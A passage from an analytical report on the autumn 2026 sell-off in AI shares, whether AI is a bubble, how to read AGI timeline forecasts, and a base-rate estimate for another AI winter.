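Nvidia's shares reached a record of $243.37 on 6 October, which valued the company at about $5.9 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang's Return Adds $1 Trillion To Nvidia* (2026). At the end of the month, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta reported their third-quarter results. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, was about minus $45 billion, compared with plus $36 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that these three and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion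 in market value after their results. Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent.

A market crash is a sharp fall in share prices, while an AI winter is a long decline in funding for and interest in AI research. One can happen without the other. The Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, but internet use kept growing. In Britain, the government cut support for AI research after the Lighthill report of 1973 criticised the field's progress. A fall in Nvidia's share price would therefore be weak evidence of an AI winter unless research funding also fell and stayed low for several years.

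Anthropic went public during the resulting slump. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its projected range of $70–78, and they opened the next day at $111.50 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). They closed just above $97 on a day when American indices hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). SpaceX later sold extra shares, which brought its total to $85.7 billion.

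On 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 3.7 per cent and closed in a correction, at least 10 per cent below its peak. On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and the company's shares rose 31 per cent, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, attributes the gain to Huang's return. The S&P 500 rose 4.75 per cent that day and the Nasdaq Composite 6.5 per cent, their biggest daily gains since April 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Shares Surge 36.6% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO* (2026).

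The recovery soon faded. On 24 November the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and Anthropic's shares fell below $83. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* reports further heavy falls on the 25th, after the government proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners.

| Date | Event | Nvidia's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record high | $243.37 |
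| 8 November | Huang admits to an affair | About $187 before the news |
| 11 November | Last close before Huang resigns | $173.73 |
| 20 November | S&P 500 enters a correction | $125.53 |
| 23 November | Huang returns | About $165 |
| 24 November | Megaspeed goes on the blacklist | $155.38 |
| 25 November | AI shares fall worldwide | $143.78 in early trading |

A third wave of selling came on Friday 4 December, the day after senators questioned Huang. The news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably delay its 10-Q, the quarterly report that listed American companies must file. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 per cent. Shares in Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, fell 9.5 per cent to their lowest price in more than three years, after the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI's revenue was behind target.

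The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite closed down 2.4 per cent that day and the S&P 500 closed down 1.5 per cent, though both finished the week about where they had started. An index of chipmakers lost 6.4 per cent but was still up 32 per cent for the year.

### Separating the causes

One way to distinguish a problem with AI from a problem with the economy is to compare AI shares with other shares on the same day. On 24 November most American shares rose while AI shares fell, according to HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*. On 4 December rising shares in the S&P 500 outnumbered falling ones by 1.3 to 1, even though the index fell. On both days investors were mainly selling AI shares. On 25 November the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which depends less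 on technology, was down 1.7 per cent in early trading, so the tariffs and a report of 3.8 per cent inflation probably contributed to the fall.

The worries specific to AI were the borrowing to fund data centres, the uncertain return on them, and the chance of tighter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

Higher interest rates are a more general cause, but they hurt AI companies more than most. In late November the American government was paying 4.91 per cent to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate on 9 December. HeadTopics attributes the government's borrowing rate partly to the war with Iran. When investors can earn 5 per cent elsewhere instead of 4, a $100 profit ten years away is worth about $61 to them instead of $68, a drop of 9 per cent. A $100 profit due next year loses only about 1 per cent. Much of the profit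 investors expect from AI is years away, and the companies are borrowing to build for it. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI told clients that "AI stress is not mostly due to the Fed", but he thought it was no coincidence that both were happening at once.

The scandal explains much, but not all, of Nvidia's fall. NDTV Profit reports that the shares lost nearly 33 per cent between Huang's admission and 20 November, which implies a price of about $187 beforehand. The shares had therefore already fallen about $56 from their record, almost half of the total fall of $118. The scandal can't have caused the drop in October. Huang's return recovered about two thirds of the loss since his admission, but it did not prevent the falls that followed.

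### How likely it is that AI is a bubble

*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers at the University of Cambridge and London Business School to measure bubbles from newspaper coverage. They used a language model to search about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* for those that discussed financial markets in substance. The model found 468,000 and scored each for signs of speculation, and the researchers combined the scores in three statistical models. The resulting index gave a 97 per cent probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026, compared with 94 per cent before the dot-com crash.

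The researchers found that journalists constantly warn of bubbles that never burst, so their index measures whether warnings are more intense than usual. That is a sensible correction, but a 97 per cent probability of a bubble does not mean that a crash this year is equally likely. Such an index is also hard to test, because there have been few large bubbles in 170 years. A language model that learned about the dot-com crash in training may also find more warnings in articles from 1999 than a reader at the time would have.

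Prices can rise too far even when investors are behaving sensibly. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises two explanations of the AI boom that economists at the bank offered in August. The rational explanation is that investors can lose only what they put in, while their possible gains have no clear limit, so it makes sense to pay a high price for a small chance of enormous profits. The behavioural explanation is that investors are overconfident. The economists expect a correction in both cases, but a faster and more severe one if investors have been overconfident.

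Large institutions have disagreed too. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* describes two reports published in London on the same day in October 2025. The Bank of England warned that shares were at increased risk of falling, while Goldman Sachs reached a different conclusion.

People who expect a correction rather than a collapse usually point to earnings. The economist Dambisa Moyo, in *Are we in a financial bubble*, argued before the autumn falls that the dot-com boom had depended on start-ups, while the AI boom depends on companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet, whose established revenues limit how far their value can drop. She thought the bubble was more likely to deflate than burst. Later figures give her some support:

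- Earnings per share in the S&P 500 were on course to grow by more than 25 per cent for a third quarter in a row, according to HeadTopics.
- Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX increased their combined profit by about 21 per cent in a year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).
- Nvidia traded at about 13.5 times its past year's earnings even after its jump on 23 November, which is cheap for a fast-growing company.

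These profits depend on the boom continuing. Nvidia earns most of its money from other companies' capital spending. If its earnings halved, the same share price would be 27 times earnings. The cloud companies pay for chips up front but deduct the cost from their profits over several years, which is how they could report record profits while three of them ran out of free cash flow. Because of their earnings, the largest companies are unlikely to disappear the way many dot-com companies did, but they could still cut investment.

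### What a burst bubble would do to the economy

The economist Paul Krugman leaves open whether AI is a bubble, but he thinks that if it is one and it bursts, this would almost surely cause a recession. He is much less sure how deep the recession would be, though he expects it to be worse than the one after the 1990s technology boom. He thinks even a short recession would lead to a painfully slow recovery, with high unemployment for several years.

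The investment is so large that cutting it could plausibly cause a recession. The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 equals a little over 2 per cent of American GDP, though part of it pays for imported chips and foreign sites. If they halved it, the economy would lose up to 1 per cent of its demand, before counting reduced spending by laid-off construction workers and households whose shares had fallen.

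A slow recovery would matter more for AI than a deep recession, because customers would have less to spend on AI products for years and governments short of tax revenue might cut research grants. A crash could then reach the last two stages of the test. But companies needing to save money might buy more AI if it cost less than the labour it replaced.

### Autumn 2026 against the test

| Stage | Evidence by 4 December 2026 | Score |
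|---|---|---|
| 1. Prices fall | Nvidia fell 48 per cent from its record to its lowest close, but the big cloud companies were down only about 27 per cent and the Nasdaq-100 briefly 20 per cent | Reached by Nvidia, not by AI shares in general |
| 2. Finance tightens | Borrowing costs more, but Anthropic raised over $100 billion in November | Early signs |
| 3. Companies cut investment | In late October the big companies still planned to increase it | Not reached |
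| 4. Research shrinks | No clear sign, and figures on grants come out late | Unknown |
| 5. People leave | Two months are too short to tell | Unknown |

The figure for the cloud companies comes from Krugman, who adds that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default has soared. Investors expect more defaults than they did, but they have not necessarily stopped lending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24.

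Anthropic's share sale is stronger evidence that money was still available, because it came near the bottom of the November slump. The company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, worth about $79 billion. It also raised $26 billion privately from investors including Google, Nvidia and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). But those investors are also its suppliers, and the public investors soon lost money, so the next AI company to sell shares may get a worse price.

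Smaller companies are in more danger. CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren rent out computing power and depend heavily on borrowing, and shares in each fell more than 11 per cent on 4 December. If financing becomes scarce, they will probably be the first to have to stop building.

The companies still plan to increase their investment. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion of capex by the four largest in the first nine months of 2026, about twice what they spent in the whole of 2024. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) reports that Alphabet's finance chief expects a significant increase in 2027. But UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Oracle expects its capex to fall in its 2029 financial year, after peaking in the two years before. Oracle says its growth will pay for itself by then, so this fall would not be a sign of a winter.

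Nearly all of these plans date from before the November falls, and they depend on outside money. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24. If lenders refuse to cover that gap, the companies will have to spend less or sell more shares. But they can't cut spending quickly, because much of it is already under contract. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments. During the November slump, Nvidia forecast higher revenue for this quarter, which suggests that its customers had not yet cancelled many orders.

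Research is harder to judge. Microsoft has offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees, according to Finance.ua. But it is unclear how many of them work on AI, and companies often cut other staff to pay for data centres.

Alphabet has promised to give details of its 2027 spending with its next results, early in the new year, when its rivals will also report. If several of these companies plan to spend less than in 2026, and blame a lack of finance or demand rather than late deliveries like those at Microsoft, the slump will have begun to spread from share prices to investment.

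## Reading forecasts of general intelligence and of a new winter

Forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the end of the century, and some researchers think it already exists. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of the spread arises because they are predicting different events. Predictions of an AI winter are even harder to compare because most don't include a date.

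### What to check in a forecast

A forecast needs an event that would settle it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review that the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. The last of its nine predictions for the next 12 months is "AGI 2027". Benaich doesn't define AGI, so when the 12 months are over, he and his critics could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

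The exact question matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The experts were asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and their forecast was 23 per cent. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this figure as the experts' probability that rapid progress would happen by 2030, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism. The two can differ, because someone who thought rapid progress impossible might still expect a fifth of the panel to say it had happened.

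Many forecasts are also conditional. For example, the research project AI Impacts asks the AI researchers it surveys to assume that science continues without major disruption (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). If a world war stopped research for a decade, the resulting delay wouldn't make their forecasts wrong.

It also matters who answered a survey and when. AI Impacts published its newest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Second-hand figures need checking too. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives 2040 as the result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the survey's own paper gives 2047.

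Finally, a forecaster's track record helps readers judge new forecasts. Benaich graded his ten predictions for the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong. He deserves credit for publishing the score, but success at predicting the next year's industry news is weak evidence of skill at predicting AGI.

### What AI Impacts' surveys measure

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The first, in 2016, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2061 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

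In the surveys, researchers also estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation. The latest estimate is 2098, 56 years later than the one for every task. The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. At least one of the two dates must be a poor guide to what researchers believe, but it is unclear which.

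AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the date for occupations, and recommends combining the two. Both dates have moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and then to 2098.

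Some of the movement could come from changes in who answered. The 2016 survey covered two conferences, while those from 2023 onwards covered six publications and conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in late 2019. Their forecast date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

In the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample. The forecast dates could therefore be too late, if these researchers know about progress that others haven't seen. But their absence could also remove some people with a financial reason for optimism.

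Earlier polls show how much forecasts depend on who is asked. Respondents in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050, well before the date AI Impacts obtained in 2016. Müller and Bostrom's respondents included attendees of AGI conferences, who gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

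### Forecasts from panels, a website and a scenario

The LEAP panel uses a more demanding definition of general intelligence than most. Lee summarises it as AI that beats a professional in the top tenth on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects such AI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

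Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives a median probability of 80 per cent. AGI counts as having arrived if most panel members agree that it exists. Half of the 80 per cent falls by 2050, so the experts give AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance by then and would give it an even chance only at a later date. Newspapers usually leave out the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

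Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system that passes a text-based Turing test, does well at school-level mathematics and language puzzles, and learns an old video game. The harder one requires a longer and tougher Turing test and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. In late July 2026, the site's forecasters expected the easier standard to be met in August 2028 and the harder one in October 2032. These forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra.

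The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025 in which AI overtakes people in 2027. That year was closer to the group's most likely year than to its average expectation, though readers often took it for the average. When a forecast allows for long delays, the most likely year comes before the year by which the chance of the event reaches 50%.

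The group's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In February 2026 it judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario, and it moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April, Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder", able to replace the programmers at an AI company, in 2028. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he wrote that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all, as Mother Jones reports.

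An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing rate, is a separate event from the arrival of AGI or of an automated coder. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that other experts share Kokotajlo's alarm and think superintelligence could arrive next year. Mother Jones says the most extreme warnings are still outliers, even among people who worry about AI. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but Kokotajlo's dates have moved by a year or more several times in 2026, so his newest one could easily move again.

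### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benaich, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI can replace an AI company's programmers | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests on a computer | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including one with a robot | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
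| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals on nearly all non-physical work at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Both the forecasters and the definitions differ across the table, so the fairest way to measure the effect of a definition is to compare answers from the same group. AI Impacts' date moves by 56 years when "every task" is changed to "every occupation", and Metaculus's date moves by four years when the tests are changed.

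The date of a forecast also depends heavily on whether AI must be doing the work or only able to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs. It then gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within another ten years, by around 2044.

Different groups given the same definition also make noticeably different forecasts, though the definition has a larger effect. The LEAP experts and superforecasters are only three years apart on AGI. Both groups differ more from the public. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

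Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of this small sample (23 people) thought AGI already existed. Another 24 per cent expected it within two years, but 52 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough.

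The two Metaculus questions probably set a lower bar in some ways than Competent AGI, the standard used here, though the second also requires a robot, which Competent AGI doesn't. The LEAP definition sets a higher bar because it requires matching the top tenth of professionals rather than the median. The date by which Competent AGI has a 50% chance of arriving should therefore be earlier than the LEAP panel's date for its own definition, but none of these forecasters has estimated it.

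### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, whose ten-year forecast for chess was about 30 years too early, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was plainly wrong. In the other famous example, which Kahn cites, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the remark is poor evidence of what he believed.

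In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. A date about 20 years away is close enough to be exciting, but far enough away that the forecaster may well have retired before it arrives.

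The latest date researchers gave AI Impacts was 18 years away at the time, which closely fits the pattern of forecasts that are always about 20 years away. But if researchers always said 20 years, the date would get a year later every year. Instead, it moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, so researchers seem to have been responding to something, presumably the rapid progress over that period.

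Published predictions also make the field look more optimistic than it was, because people remember the bold ones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* mentions a poll from 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, in which most respondents correctly thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away.

The same problem affects recent scorecards. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September. The only one that had come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the website chooses the loudest predictions, and five cases are too few for a useful failure rate.

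### Predictions that came too late

Since 2025 most forecasts that have been checked against results have instead underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 per cent by the time the institute published the results.

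Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same on several other measures:

- In spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year. According to Todd, a model had already reached three hours in April.
- Todd himself expected a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was 94 per cent by September.
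- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had passed $100 billion by July.
- In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the proof.

Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so these results support his view, but he also reports his own mistakes. He thinks revenue is the only measure on which he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, though he says the outcome is still within his confidence interval. He finds AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

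Forecasters had good reason to be cautious in early 2025, because nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd says he often split the difference between the faster and slower trends. Past AI winters may also have made forecasters cautious. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how those winters gave AI researchers a reputation for promising too much, after which academics avoided speculating about the future.

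These errors don't justify moving every AGI date earlier by the same amount, because nearly all the errors concern benchmarks or revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Experts may therefore underestimate progress on tests but be roughly right about work. If so, AGI as defined by test scores will arrive earlier than they forecast, but AGI as defined by jobs may not.

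### Warnings of another winter

The clearest successful warning came from the 1984 conference, where Roger Schank foresaw that inexperienced corporate AI groups would disappoint their employers. Recent warnings have done worse so far. In his 2018 paper on deep learning, Gary Marcus called another winter one of the biggest risks of overhyping AI. He wrote that if driverless cars disappointed people too, the whole field could suffer a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. Driverless cars took much longer than their makers promised, but funding for AI grew anyway. Marcus gave no date or probability, so his warning can't be scored as a forecast.

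On 6 October 2022, *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked whether a new winter was near "after nearly ten years of hype". It raised concerns about self-driving cars and said that AI had failed to predict the course of the Covid-19 pandemic and had done less for healthcare than people expected. The paper described these disappointments fairly, but OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks later, and the next boom came from text generation, which the paper had treated as one application among many. Success in one area of AI can prevent a winter even when the field's most famous project fails.

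William Eden gave a fuller argument in a long Twitter thread in early 2023. He thought AI was too unreliable for the most valuable work, that computing power would most likely grow by no more than another factor of 100, and that AI products wouldn't earn much. Analysts had told him that a ChatGPT answer then cost three to five times as much as a Google search. His doubts about reliability are still partly justified. His limit on computing power hasn't been tested yet, because a hundredfold increase takes five years if it keeps pace with the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales. Anthropic's revenue shows that he was wrong about demand, though the industry isn't yet reliably profitable.

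Unlike most such arguments, a March 2023 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum defined a winter (a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI) and gave it a 5 per cent chance by 2030. It argued that past winters came from a failure to produce impressive results, whereas people were already keen to pay for chatbots. That argument has held up well. The reply also predicted that ChatGPT and similar products would be profitable within one or two years, but OpenAI was still making large losses in 2025.

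The 5 per cent forecast defines a winter differently from this report. Investment could halve for a single year and recover before researchers left the field, so anyone forecasting both should give a full winter a lower probability than a halving of investment. The period the forecast covers also has several years left.

The press returned to the subject of an AI winter in 2025. Kahn mentions a Bloomberg columnist who asked in August whether it had finally arrived and a *Telegraph* headline that the next one was coming. Both were responses to the MIT claim that 95 per cent of organisations got no return from AI, and to disappointment over GPT-5. In October the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund warned of a bubble, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The falls of autumn 2026 support the worry about a bubble more than the press's worry about a winter. The four largest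 spenders planned to increase their capital expenditure by over three quarters in the year after these warnings.

Some reassurances about a winter were no better supported. *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG, who called a winter a remote possibility and said it was "early spring". Hall gave no number either, and his firm sells technology advice.

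### A base rate for winters

A base rate gives a starting estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's mood. AI has been a named field for about 70 years, and most histories count two winters in that time. The formula for the yearly rate is:

r = (k + 0.5) ÷ 70

Here k is the number of winters that have begun. The extra 0.5 is a standard correction for small samples. Without it, a field that had never had a winter would appear to have no chance of one. The chance that a winter begins within n years is 1 − e^(−r × n).

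| Winters counted | Yearly rate | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, if Haigh is right about the 1970s | 2.1% | 10% | 19% |
| Two, the usual count | 3.6% | 16% | 30% |
| Three, as Kahn counts them | 5.0% | 22% | 39% |

Kahn counts three winters by treating the neglect of neural networks in the 1990s as a separate one, although it overlaps with the slump after expert systems. The ten-year column is the most relevant to the claim that no winter will begin before the end of 2036. The forum reply's 5 per cent covers about seven years, for which the two-winter rate gives 22 per cent, so its author evidently thought conditions in 2023 were much safer than usual.

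Two winters are too few to estimate a yearly rate precisely. The 95 per cent range runs from about 0.6 to 9.2 per cent a year, which gives a probability of 6 to 60 per cent over ten years. The calculation also treats every year as equally risky. A new winter can't begin during an old one, so if the first lasted about six years and the second about twenty, a winter could have begun in only 44 of the years counted. Using only those years raises the ten-year probability from 30 to 43 per cent.

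Counting booms instead of years makes another winter look even more likely. On the usual account, both earlier booms ended in a winter, and on Haigh's account, one of them did. But two booms are an even smaller sample than 70 years, and counting them doesn't indicate when the present boom would end.

Several differences between today and an average year since 1956 raise the estimated chance of a new winter. A few companies do most of the spending, so a handful of decisions could cut it sharply. Payments on computing contracts rise steeply over the next few years, and the market fall of 2026 has made borrowing more expensive. Company leaders have also promised AGI within a few years, so investors could react badly if it hasn't arrived by then.

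Other conditions make another AI winter less likely. AI has far more paying customers than it did in the 1980s, models are still improving quickly, and no single sponsor could end the funding.

Some developments make a new winter less likely in one way and more likely in another. Faster progress brings in customers, but it also makes governments more likely to impose a long pause. Better efficiency lowers the cost of research, but it could also reduce the value of data centres that companies built with borrowed money.

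These judgements can change a forecast substantially. A 30 per cent chance of a winter means odds of 3 to 7. Someone who thinks present conditions double those odds should move to 6 to 7, or 46 per cent, while someone who thinks they halve them should move to 3 to 14, or 18 per cent. To bring the chance down to 5 per cent, favourable conditions would have to reduce the odds by a factor of about eight.
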